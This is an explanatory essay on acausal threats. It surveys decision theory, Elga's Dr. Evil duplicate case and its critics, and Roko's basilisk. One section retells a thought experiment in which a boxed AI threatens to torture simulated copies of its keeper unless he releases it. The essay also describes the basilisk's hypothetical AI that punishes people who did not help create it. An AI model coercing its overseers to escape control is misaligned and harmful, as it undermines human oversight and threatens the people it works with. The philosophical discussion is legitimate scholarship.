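# Which agents can be influenced by acausal threats, and how the class of possible targets is defined

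## What is an acausal threat, and what does it mean to be influenced by one?

An acausal threat is a conditional intention to harm by which one agent, the threatener, hopes to change the behaviour of another, the target, without sending it any message or physical signal. The threatener relies on the target to work out the threat for itself, and to give in because it believes the threatener can predict its behaviour or is running simulated copies of it. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, and from philosophical work on self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when one is. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to build it.

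Most of the literature consists of thought experiments like that one. Much of the disagreement is about which agents such a threat could affect and what rule determines its target class, the set of agents it applies to.

### What the message does

A robber tells his victim to hand over his wallet or be shot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of Robert Nozick's 1969 analysis of such cases, which has six conditions. P coerces Q into not doing A if (1) P aims to keep Q from doing A; (2) P communicates a claim to Q; (3) the claim indicates that P will respond to A in a way that makes doing A less attractive to Q than not doing it; (4) Q finds the claim credible; (5) Q does not do A; and (6) part of Q's reason is to make P's response less likely. An acausal threat by definition fails the second condition, because P does not communicate the claim to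 Q.

The message conveys the harm and the demand, and shows that the threatener would go through with it. Schelling (1980), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explains why the second part is harder. A country that says it will fight if attacked may only be describing its own incentives. But a driver who threatens to ram any car that doesn't give way would also hurt himself by doing it. He has no reason to ram the other car before its driver decides and none afterwards, and he benefits only if the other driver believes that he would. So he has to commit himself, perhaps by staking his reputation or by handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. Then he has to communicate both the threat and the commitment. Schelling notes that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. By that reasoning, a target in an unreachable part of the universe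 should be the safest of all.

### Prediction and copies as substitutes

Agents might be able to use prediction in place of messages. *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes two players in separate rooms who cannot communicate. Each has a supercomputer with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. One player thinks of a deal, checks in the simulation whether the other would accept it and stick to it, and knows that the other is doing the same. They can reach an agreement, called an acausal trade, although no information has left either room. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Acausal trade* requires much less. The agents need not resemble each other or have direct evidence that the other exists, so long as each can assign some probability to a suitable partner and predict its behaviour well enough.

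An acausal trade becomes extortion when the benefit on offer is replaced with a harm. *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question posted on LessWrong, defines acausal extortion as one agent applying a negative incentive to influence a second agent, when the second models the first. The target learns of the threat by predicting the threatener rather than by receiving a message, and the threatener predicts the target's response instead of waiting for it.

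*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case called Counterfactual Blackmail, which is halfway between an ordinary threat and an acausal one. The blackmailer sends a demand, which an acausal threat does not include, but he decides whether to send it by predicting the target's response. In the example, a researcher obtains the source code of an artificial agent that trades on the stock market, and can predict perfectly what it will do. He has a virus that would cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent wires him $100 million within a day. Because he is very averse to risk, he releases the virus and sends the demand only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

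The other substitute is a copy, which here means a duplicate or simulation whose experiences the original cannot tell from its own. *The Hour I First Believed* credits the argument to Stuart Armstrong and calls it "simulation capture". An AI locked in a box tells its keeper that it is simulating a million conscious copies of him and will torture them unless he lets it out. The keeper doesn't care about copies. The AI replies that it started the simulations five minutes ago, and that he and the million copies are all hearing this conversation. If he thinks he is equally likely to be any of them, his chance of being the original is one in 1,000,001.

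The boxed machine tells its keeper about the copies, so its threat is not acausal. In an acausal version, the keeper would have to infer that the copies exist. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him. Prediction and copies give the target different reasons to comply. A predicted target worries about how the threatener's conduct correlates with its own choice, while a copied target worries about whether it is the original or one of the copies. A threatener can also use both prediction and copies, as the alien in *Is acausal extortion possible?* does.

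### How the target weighs its own choice

Whether a predictor gives an agent a reason to comply depends on what the agent should count when it compares its options. Decision theorists debate this using Newcomb's problem. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one. The transparent box holds a thousand dollars, and the opaque box holds either a million or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone, and she has already left.

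Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". The money is in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes yields a thousand more either way, so a CDT agent takes both. Since the predictor foresees this, the agent usually gets only a thousand.

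An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. Taking one box indicates an expected payoff of 990,000 dollars (0.99 × 1,000,000), while taking both indicates 11,000 (0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000), so the agent takes one. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) adds the condition that the predictor be accurate enough, but with these prizes any accuracy above 50.05% is sufficient.

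Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is computed. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. An FDT agent therefore treats the prediction as varying with its choice, and takes one box.

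A prisoner's dilemma against one's own copy has the same structure. Two agents who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because it cannot affect the other room and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever happens there. Its copy does the same. EDT and FDT agents cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the copy needn't be perfect. If the other player matches the agent's choice 90% of the time, agents who cooperate get $900,000 on average and agents who defect get $101,000.

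EDT and FDT disagree about correlations that don't involve a model of the agent. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. EDT advises against smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion, and so of cancer. FDT permits it because a lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision. Real predictors may fall somewhere between a simulation and a lesion. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) finds that FDT applies most clearly when the predictor simulates the agent's thought, and less clearly when she sorts people into categories and goes by what earlier members of the category did. FDT therefore applies less clearly to a threatener who knows only that "agents like this usually give in." Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge a gap in FDT, which is that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about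 a fixed procedure giving an output it doesn't actually give.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), due to Wei Dai, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. Soares and Fallenstein describe UDT as combining FDT's idea of controlling every instance of one's algorithm with the idea of choosing a whole plan (what to do upon each possible observation) and sticking to it. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, an agent who sees the million gains a thousand by taking both boxes, so CDT and EDT recommend doing that. UDT recommends leaving the thousand, because agents with that policy are the ones who find the million. FDT gives the same recommendation, and Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a formulation of FDT that also selects policies, so the two theories can be treated together for most purposes.

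In Counterfactual Blackmail, a CDT agent that finds the virus already released pays 100 million to save 150 million. An agent that selects policies decides beforehand to refuse, and still refuses after the virus is released. This agent does better overall, but that doesn't show that refusing is the rational act. In a critical review of FDT, Schwarz lists blackmail among the standard examples of situations where an agent would do better to be irrational.

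### Threats and offers

Threats and offers are both proposals to do something if and only if the other party acts in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on coercion distinguishes them by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline. A robber's victim would normally keep both her wallet and her health, and either choice leaves her worse off than that, so the robber's proposal is a threat. A customer who turns down a package holiday is no worse off than before, so the salesman is making an offer.

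Choosing the baseline is difficult. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to spare him if he does A. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers what ought to happen, so the proposal counts as a threat.

Neither baseline works well for agents that never meet. They have no normal course of dealings, and a moral baseline would require a theory of what strangers in unreachable places owe each other. The baseline here is what the other party would have done if it were not trying to influence the target. Proposing a harm that would go ahead only as leverage is a threat, while proposing to stop a harm that the other party would have done anyway, for its own reasons, is an offer. A proposal to stop a harm is still a threat if the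 other party started the harm in order to get something for stopping it.

This awkwardly classes the slave owner's proposal as an offer if the beatings really had nothing to do with controlling the slave. The moral baseline is the right one for judging whether the owner wrongs him. Motive is the better guide to who can be influenced, because a general refusal to bargain may remove the reason for harm meant as leverage but does not prevent harm that would have happened anyway.

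### Aimed at, moved, harmed

According to Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists treat "coerce" as a success verb. On that view, a robber whose victim refuses has not coerced her. Others apply the word to the robber's technique, whether or not it works. The disagreement matters less if we describe separately what the threatener intended, what the target did and what the target suffered.

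A threatener targets an agent when it intends its conditional harm to change that agent's behaviour. The threat influences the agent when the agent complies at least partly because of it. In Kiener's example, a victim thinks a robber's gun is fake but hands over her money because she pities him. The robber targeted her and she complied, but the threat didn't influence her. Whether an agent is harmed is a separate question, which depends on what the threatener does and need not depend on the agent's state of mind.

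A threatener can harm an agent without influencing what it does. The simplest case is a target that understands the threat, refuses to comply, and is punished for it. A target that never thought of the threat cannot comply because of it, but could still be punished. When the threat involves copies, the threatener may try to influence the original by harming simulations of it.

An agent can also comply when nobody is threatening it. It might reason its way to a threatener that doesn't exist, or to one that exists but wants nothing from it. The lack of any message is ordinarily decent evidence that nobody is making a threat, but it is no evidence here, because an acausal threat never comes with one. In the title question, an agent is "influenced" if reasoning about such a threat changes what it does.

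### Payoffs for a worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured anything of the kind, and a target's units need not be comparable with a threatener's.

| What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | −1 | +5 |
| Target refuses, threatener punishes | −10 | −1 |
| Target refuses, threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |

Punishing lowers the threatener's payoff by 1, so the threatener would not punish anyone it did not want to influence. The proposal is therefore a threat by the baseline above. If punishing itself raised the threatener's payoff by 1, the same proposal would be an offer to refrain from punishing.

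Follow-through (carrying out the harm after the target has refused) loses the threatener 1 and gains it nothing, which is Schelling's commitment problem again. Committing in advance can still benefit the threatener. If it is bound to punish every refusal, it comes out ahead on average when the threat brings about compliance with a probability above 1/6, because at 1/6 the expected gain (5 × 1/6) equals the expected loss (1 × 5/6).

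The target's response depends a good deal on whether the threatener punishes actual or predicted refusal. If the threatener will exist later and can find out what the target did, punishment is an ordinary effect of refusing. Even a CDT agent then complies if it puts the chance of follow-through above 10%, since it loses 1 by complying and 10 if punished. Only the way the threat reached it was acausal. Now suppose that the threatener acts on a prediction it has already made, with 99% accuracy, and punishes whenever it predicted refusal. A CDT agent refuses, because complying loses it 1 and cannot change the prediction. An EDT agent complies, because it expects to lose 1.1 by complying (the 1, plus a 1% chance of losing 10 by mistake) and 9.9 by refusing. FDT and UDT agents also comply if the threatener would punish predicted refusers regardless of the circumstances. If it would instead leave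 alone any agent it expected to refuse, they lose nothing by refusing.

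## Can a threat against copies move the original?

A threatener that cannot harm its target might still threaten to harm a copy of it. The standard example is from Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and plans to destroy the Earth with a bomb. The Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, who lives in a replica of the battlestation in the PDF's laboratory. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the message too. If Dup performs the actions of surrendering within the next ten minutes, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise, it will torture him.

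Dr. Evil knows that the PDF never sends false or misleading messages. He doesn't care what happens to duplicates, and the PDF cannot hurt him. So if he is certain that he is Dr. Evil, he has no reason to surrender. Elga argues that he cannot reasonably stay certain once he has read the message, and that he ought to surrender in case he is Dup.

Like the boxed AI's threat to its keeper, this threat comes with a message. The message influences Dr. Evil only by convincing him that Dup exists and that the PDF will punish Dup for refusing. An agent that reached the same beliefs by reasoning alone would face the same choice, but it is harder to say whether anyone could reach such beliefs about a simulator that sends no message.

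### Centered worlds and INDIFFERENCE

Dr. Evil remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind. He can trust these memories as a record of Dr. Evil's life, but they aren't evidence that he is Dr. Evil rather than Dup, because Dup has the same ones. Elga illustrates this with the case of O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the earlier waking. When he wakes at 1:00 he remembers no earlier waking, but he shouldn't conclude that it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either.

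To work out how uncertain Dr. Evil should be, Elga uses David Lewis's notion of a centered world. A possible world is a complete way for things to be. A centered world, written (*w*, *i*, *t*), is a possible world together with one individual in it and one time, and it represents being that individual at that time. Elga calls two centered worlds similar if they belong to the same possible world and the two individuals, at their respective times, are in states that they could not tell apart from the inside. His principle, INDIFFERENCE, is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence" (degree of belief). Dr. Evil should therefore give a credence of 1/2 to being Dup.

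The principle applies only to centered worlds that belong to the same possible world. Without that restriction, everyone would have to think it just as likely that they were a deceived brain in a vat in some other possible world as that they were where they seem to be. Elga calls this absurd. He thinks we may reasonably give very little credence to the hypothesis that our senses mislead us about what the world contains. But once an agent is confident that the world contains several individuals in its own state, he sees no similar excuse for dismissing the hypothesis that it is one of the others. In an example he borrows from Hartry Field, a maintenance man dusting some brains in vats notices that they are all receiving their experiences from a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If there are very many such brains, the man should be confident that he is one of them.

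INDIFFERENCE is a rule for how an agent that already believes copies of it exist should divide its credence among the individuals it might be. It gives no reason to believe that such copies exist.

### How much doubt is enough

Elga assigns no numbers to the outcomes, but we can adapt the illustrative payoffs from the worked example above to his case if we assume that only the original loses anything by surrendering, because Dup has no real bomb to give up.

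| | He is Dr. Evil | He is Dup |
|---|---|---|
| He surrenders | −1 | 0 |
| He refuses | 0 | −10 |

Let *p* be his credence that he is Dup. His expected loss is 1 − *p* if he surrenders and 10*p* if he refuses, so surrendering is better when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* is above 1/11 (about 9%). At a credence of 1/2, he expects to lose 0.5 by surrendering and 5 by refusing. Surrendering is still better at *p* = 1/10, when he thinks he is nine times as likely to be the original as the duplicate.

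This leaves some room for doubt about the message as well. If Dr. Evil gives credence *q* to Dup's existing at all, INDIFFERENCE splits that credence evenly and makes *p* equal to *q*/2. Surrender is then better when *q* is above 2/11, or about 18%. Adding duplicates helps the PDF less than one might expect. With *k* duplicates *p* is *qk*/(*k* + 1), so going from one duplicate to a million roughly doubles *p*, and the required *q* never falls below 1/11. A threatener cannot make up for serious doubt about whether its copies exist by claiming to have more of them. (This treats *q* as fixed. Some theories of self-locating belief would raise *q* as *k* grows, on the ground that worlds with more people like oneself are more likely. INDIFFERENCE takes no side on that, because it compares only individuals in the same world.)

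Threats against copies can influence agents that threats based on prediction cannot, because this calculation doesn't depend on an unusual decision theory. If the man reading the message is Dup, refusing causes his torture, so a CDT agent has to take it into account. The CDT agent in the worked example ignored a threatener that acted on a prediction it had already made, but the same agent surrenders to the PDF if it accepts INDIFFERENCE and cares enough about its own pain.

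### The brain race

Elga isn't entirely comfortable with his conclusion. If INDIFFERENCE is right, Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in a state matching his own and set to be tortured if it surrendered. On reading the PDF's message, he would be confident that he was one of those brains, so he would refuse to surrender. The PDF could have prepared thousands of brains of its own, to be tortured for refusing, and Dr. Evil could have prepared millions. Elga calls this a "brain race" and dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth should depend on it.

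Suppose that *k* duplicates face punishment for refusing and *m* for surrendering, and that each punishment is a loss of 10. Counting the original, Dr. Evil is equally likely to be any of *k* + *m* + 1 individuals. His average loss is 10*k*/(*k* + *m* + 1) if he refuses and (10*m* + 1)/(*k* + *m* + 1) if he surrenders. Surrender is therefore better when 10*k* > 10*m* + 1, which means *k* > *m* because both are whole numbers. The PDF's threat works if even one more duplicate faces punishment for refusing than for surrendering. If the numbers are equal, Dr. Evil does better by refusing.

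A side with fewer duplicates can compensate by punishing them more severely. If Dr. Evil's punishment were twice as bad as the PDF's, he would need only about half as many brains. He would also need to expect the punishment to happen, so he would face the same commitment problem as any other threatener.

A referee for Elga's paper objected that Dr. Evil believes in the brains only because he remembers installing them, and if he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he isn't one of them. Elga replies, as he did about the childhood memories, that the memory is good evidence that Dr. Evil installed the brains but no evidence about whether the person remembering it is Dr. Evil.

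The wording of INDIFFERENCE also has a loophole, which Weatherson (2005) points out in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*. A centered world specifies every detail, including those the agent knows nothing about. Suppose Dr. Evil hears of a new element whose half-life is between one and two nanoseconds. There are uncountably many possible values, so he gives each a credence of zero, which means that every centered world also gets a credence of zero. All his centered worlds then have equal credence whatever he thinks about who he is, so he can be certain that he is on the moon without violating the principle. Weatherson closes the loophole by applying the principle to properties such as being Dup instead of to complete centered worlds, and suspects that Elga should accept the change.

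The oddness of the brain race doesn't show that INDIFFERENCE is false. A rule for forming beliefs can be correct even if it gives people an incentive to build vats. An agent that follows INDIFFERENCE will respond to a threat based on all the copies it believes exist, including those that it or its allies made to protect it.

### Elga's argument for equal credence

With one duplicate, any credence above 1/11 is enough, so it hardly matters whether the right figure is 1/2 or 1/4, but the exact figure matters a great deal in a close brain race. Elga's argument for exact equality uses three cases about a man called Al, who knows beforehand what the researchers will do.

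In DUPLICATION, researchers copy Al while he sleeps, and in the morning Al and the duplicate wake in states that neither can tell apart. In TOSS&DUPLICATION, the researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they copy Al whichever way it lands. The toss makes no difference to the copying, so Al's credence that he is the original should be the same in both cases. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe on waking after the toss:

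1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. His credence in heads, on the supposition that he is Al, should be 10%.
3. His credence in heads, on the supposition that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, should be 10%.

Let *a* be his credence that he is Al. By claims (1) and (2), the toss is independent of who he is, so his credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al is 0.1*a*, and his credence that it landed tails and he is the duplicate is 0.9(1 − *a*). Claim (3) then becomes

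0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) = 0.1,

and the only solution is *a* = 1/2.

Elga acknowledges that claim (3) is controversial and defends it with a case called COMA. This time the researchers let only Al wake if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. The other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes knows that the supposition in claim (3) is true, and knows nothing more about the coin. Al went to sleep with a credence of 10% in heads. Elga thinks Al has learned nothing relevant to the toss since then, so Al's credence should still be 10% when he wakes.

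Suppose that Al trusted his memories instead. On waking, he would conclude that he was Al and that the coin had landed heads. But the duplicate would wake with the same memories and draw the same conclusion, and nine times out of ten the duplicate is the one who wakes. Al could have worked out the night before that whoever woke would be confident of heads, although heads was unlikely. Elga takes this to show that something is wrong with trusting the memories.

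### Is the argument circular?

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, accept claims (1) and (2) but object to the defence of claim (3). They think Al does learn something relevant to the toss, because he is no longer sure who he is and knows that his identity now depends on how the coin landed. If he was already inclined to think he was Al, finding himself awake is evidence of heads. With *a* = 0.9, for example, the left-hand side of the equation above is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), so his credence in heads should rise from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if *a* = 1/2. Elga's defence of claim (3) therefore assumes the equality he set out to prove.

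Elga replied to them by email, and they summarise the exchange at the end of their paper. He suggested that claim (3) could serve as an undefended premise if it is credible for reasons that don't depend on INDIFFERENCE. They agree that this would remove the circularity, but they don't find the premise credible on its own, and they accept that intelligent people may differ about it.

Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, compares Elga's argument to a well-known mistake about the Monty Hall problem. In the textbook version, set out in *The rationality of irrationality in the Monty Hall problem* (2018), a contestant picks one of three doors, one hiding a car and the others goats. The host always opens another door to reveal a goat, then offers the contestant the chance to switch. The original pick is right with probability 1/3, so switching wins with probability 2/3. Contestants who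 stay often reason that the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car. They overlook how they came to see the goat, since the host would never have opened the door with the car. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* makes the general point that someone who learns a proposition also learns that it was the one they came to learn, out of many they might have learned instead.

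Marcoci argues that Elga relies on the same kind of mistaken reasoning that recommends staying in the Monty Hall problem. In COMA, the coin determines who wakes, so waking up plausibly gives Al evidence he can't ignore. Marcoci's doctoral thesis, *Formal explorations in collective and individual rationality* (2017), makes the same objection to every existing justification for a principle like Elga's.

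These objections leave INDIFFERENCE without a proof, but they don't show that it is false. Azhar and colleagues keep it, regarding equal credence as a reasonable default when Al has no reason to favour either hypothesis. They also agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his evil plans. That seems right when there is a single duplicate. To resist the PDF, Dr. Evil needs a reason to be over 90% confident that he is the original, and a flaw in Elga's proof doesn't provide one.

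### Doubts about the principle itself

Weatherson rejects INDIFFERENCE as well as the proof. His main complaint is that INDIFFERENCE confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability, but nobody has comparable grounds for putting a number on the chance of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks Dr. Evil's question about who he is resembles the nuclear attack more than the roulette wheel, so Dr. Evil shouldn't have a precise credence about it. He represents this state of mind by a set of probability functions, which gives the agent a range of credences instead of a single number. The two hypotheses should have the same range, since they are symmetrical, but that range might be 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.8, or even 0 to 1.

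Weatherson uses an example to show how COMA could turn a precise credence into a vague one. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this, so her credence that he rolled a two is 1/6. She knows nothing about the horses and has no definite credence that horse 2 will win. Then she learns that Mack has won his bet. She now knows that he rolled a two if and only if horse 2 won, so her credence that he rolled a two becomes as vague as her credence that horse 2 won. When Al wakes in COMA, he knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so his credence in heads may become vague in the same way. Al has no reason to move his credence up or down, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to keep it at 10%.

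Even if Weatherson is right, Dr. Evil may still have reason to surrender. Every value from 0.2 to 0.8 is above 1/11, so an agent with that range should still surrender on the payoffs above. The right choice becomes unclear only if the range extends below 1/11, and then it depends on how the agent acts on vague credences. A cautious agent that compares the worst outcomes (−1 for surrendering, −10 for refusing) surrenders even if its range is 0 to 1. The objection matters more in the brain race, where a lead of one duplicate in a million decides the outcome only if the agent gives every duplicate exactly the same credence.

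Weatherson's other objection concerns cases with no upper limit on the number of duplicates. In one, Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a fair die and torture him if it lands six. Otherwise he will let Odysseus go, make two duplicates of him, tell both the same story and roll again. If that roll is a six, he will torture both duplicates. If not, he will make two duplicates of each, and so on until he tortures someone. Whichever Odysseus he is, the next roll gives him a 1/6 chance of torture. But whatever the total number of Odysseuses, more than half of them end up tortured, such as two out of three or four out of seven. Under INDIFFERENCE, his credence in being tortured should therefore be above 1/2.

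The two answers conflict under standard probability theory. Keeping INDIFFERENCE requires giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite series of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Weatherson finds this a persuasive reason to reject INDIFFERENCE but concedes that it isn't conclusive. The conflict doesn't affect the original story, in which Dr. Evil knows that there is exactly one duplicate, but it could affect a threat that doesn't specify the number of copies.

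In *Indifference*, a 2004 blog post about Elga's paper, Schwarz rejects the principle, although the complaint about risk and uncertainty doesn't persuade him. He thinks the restriction to a single possible world is ad hoc, and asks why it should matter more than whether the two individuals live in the same city. He also thinks INDIFFERENCE still leads to scepticism. A sceptic with enough skill and money could win any argument by building a brain in a vat that matches his opponent. And since few of us can be very certain that no such brain exists anywhere in space or time, none of us should be very certain that we have hands. Schwarz prefers a rule on which credence depends on what the agent believed before the evidence came in. Dr. Evil was sure he was on the moon, so unless he is a sceptic, the message shouldn't make him doubt it.

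But Dup has the same prior beliefs, so he would be equally unimpressed, and the PDF would torture him. The same problem affects a defence that Weatherson mentions without relying on it, based on Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what the person knows. On that view, Dr. Evil may know that he is on the moon, and then his evidence rules out his being Dup. Dup doesn't know this, but he can't tell that he doesn't. Both defences suit the original well but are much less attractive to someone who is worried that he may be the copy.

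### Whose fate is at stake

A later reply to this literature, *Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024), distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about one's location. Someone who wakes without an alarm may not know what time it is, but biological processes determined when she woke. Adlam calls this superficially self-locating uncertainty, because it is really uncertainty about which possible world is actual. Dr. Evil's uncertainty is purely self-locating. He and Dup both exist in the same world, and no physical process assigned "him" to be one or the other. Adlam concludes that rationality doesn't require any particular credence here, neither 1/2 nor certainty that he is the original.

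By these definitions, the uncertainty in COMA is only superficially self-locating, because a different person wakes in the heads world than in the tails world. Elga uses that case to draw a conclusion about DUPLICATION, where the uncertainty is pure. Adlam warns against carrying intuitions from one kind of case to the other, which is another reason to doubt Elga's proof.

Adlam also argues that when an agent bets or otherwise acts on a purely self-locating credence, the credence only encodes the agent's practical goals. The payoffs above illustrate this. Before the message arrives, Dr. Evil cares only about the man on the moon, who gets 0 by refusing and −1 by surrendering, so Dr. Evil would want to make sure in advance that he refuses. Someone who cared equally about the man on the moon and the man in the laboratory would want both to surrender, because their total loss would be 1 if both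 surrendered and 10 if both refused. Acting on a credence of 1/2 is roughly equivalent to giving the two men equal weight.

An updateless agent that began by caring only about the man on the moon, as Dr. Evil originally did, would therefore refuse even after reading the message. So would a fanatic who wanted the Earth destroyed and didn't mind being tortured. Nothing Dup does affects the Earth, so the fanatic can ignore the possibility that he is Dup, however likely he thinks it is. Elga's argument is meant instead for an agent that wants to avoid being tortured itself, whether it turns out to be Dr. Evil or Dup.

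Such an agent must also believe that the copies exist. Dr. Evil believes this because the PDF tells him about Dup, and he has good reason to trust it. If he had never heard of Dup, he would have had no reason to doubt that he was on the moon, and the PDF could have tortured Dup without influencing him. The agent must also be unable to tell itself apart from the copies. Dr. Evil can't find out whether he is Dup by looking around, because the PDF controls Dup's surroundings and shows Dup the same things. He could rule it out if he had a scar or a memory that he knew Dup lacked, but differences he couldn't detect wouldn't help him. The threat can therefore influence agents that have learned of the copies, can't tell themselves apart from them, and care what happens to themselves even if they turn out to be one of the copies.

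## Must the target be able to model the threatener?

Unlike Dr. Evil, a target that receives no message has to work out for itself that a threatener exists, what it wants, and what it will do if the target refuses. People who think acausal threats can't influence humans often argue that humans are nowhere near able to do this. The dispute grew out of Roko's basilisk.

### Roko's argument

Roko posted the argument on the community blog LessWrong in July 2010. He had in mind an AI that acts on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for a hypothetical procedure that would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. A highly moral AI would want to exist as soon as possible, and donations to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes) would make its arrival more likely. Roko suggested that such an AI might therefore have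 committed itself to punishing people who knew about these risks but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would get people to give more before the AI existed.

According to the Alignment Forum's entry on the basilisk, Roko admitted that this would be unjust but thought it was the kind of injustice a utilitarian would commit. He concluded that nobody should build such an AI. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* corrects other websites, which often present him as urging people to help build it. When a commenter, Gerard, objected that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks rather than more donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

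Gerard's objection points to a weakness in the threat. The AI needs its targets' help to exist, and people who are frightened of it might instead try to stop it from being built.

### Alice and Bob

The Alignment Forum's entry restates the argument as a case about two agents who live at different times, Alice first and Bob later. Bob's program does things that Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things that she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice has his exact source code and is certain that he will exist one day.

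Alice learns everything from Bob's code that a robber's victim learns from the robber. She knows what Bob wants and what he will do if he doesn't get it. She also knows whether he would carry out the threat, which Schelling thought was harder to convey. She can learn this from the code because Bob will do whatever his program makes him do, whereas a robber can lie about his intentions.

If Bob's program contains the rule, that explains why he would punish Alice. But if he decides when the time comes, he needs a reason to punish her, and by then she has either left the money or she hasn't. A CDT Bob wouldn't waste resources on punishing her, because it couldn't change what she did. Alice would see this in his code and leave him nothing.

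Bob reasons differently if he follows UDT or timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky proposed before FDT. Alice predicts what Bob will do by running the same decision procedure he will use later, so her prediction matches his decision. With the illustrative payoffs used earlier, Bob gets 5 if the procedure outputs "punish", because Alice then pays, and 0 if it outputs "don't punish", because Alice foresees that and keeps her money. He therefore has a reason to be an agent that punishes, and he never has to do it as long as Alice complies.

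The entry states only that Bob can "seemingly" blackmail Alice. Nobody has shown formally that TDT or UDT agents give in to blackmail, and if Alice would refuse whatever she found in the code, Bob might have no reason to punish her. But the case does show that Alice's belief about Bob can take the place of a message from him, because it depends on his actual program. If the program were different, she would expect him to behave differently.

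### Who was under threat?

Different versions of the basilisk threaten different people. In the passage that the Alignment Forum's entry quotes, Roko refers to "all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than they could. This boundary makes sense if the threat is meant to raise money, since potential donors have money to give and those who know about the risks already understand what it would be for. But someone can know about existential risk without having imagined an AI that punishes people. Such a donor would belong to the class but have no way of responding to the threat, though this doesn't settle whether the donor is safe.

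Roko also said that the AI would particularly target people who had thought about his argument, because they would have a better chance of mentally simulating its source code. This version suits the decision theory better, because these people's position is most like Alice's. It also changes who the likely targets are. A penniless student who has studied the argument for weeks would be a better target than a billionaire who has only read about asteroid strikes, although the billionaire could donate far more.

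In the widest version, anyone who has heard of the future AI is at risk. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* includes people who "merely knew" that such a being might be developed. The name comes from this version, because a basilisk in this sense is information that harms whoever receives it. Only someone who has heard of the AI can respond to it. But hearing that an AI may exist one day is very different from having its source code, and this version doesn't explain why the AI would gain anything by punishing people who have only heard of it. In 2014, the magazine *Slate* limited the risk to people who had committed themselves to timeless decision theory (TDT).

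A threatener should target people who can help if it wants help, and people who have thought about the threat if it needs them to understand it. Roko's argument requires people who meet both conditions, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone met the second.

### Nothing to gain by punishing

Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned the topic from LessWrong for several years, so many people assumed he accepted the argument. He later said he had thought Roko's version was obviously wrong but feared that somebody might find a variant that worked. In 2014 he explained his objections on Reddit.

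The problem he calls most blatant is that a future agent has no incentive to carry out the threat, because punishing people uses resources without changing what they have already done. Commenters on LessWrong had made the same objection in 2010.

The objection that punishing is pointless is decisive against a threatener that follows CDT, but not against one that follows a different decision theory. A Bob that follows TDT or UDT has a reason to punish that doesn't depend on changing the past. Yudkowsky acknowledges this. Many decision theorists are unhappy with the conclusion that rational agents must always defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and he thinks most of their alternatives also weaken the objection to punishing.

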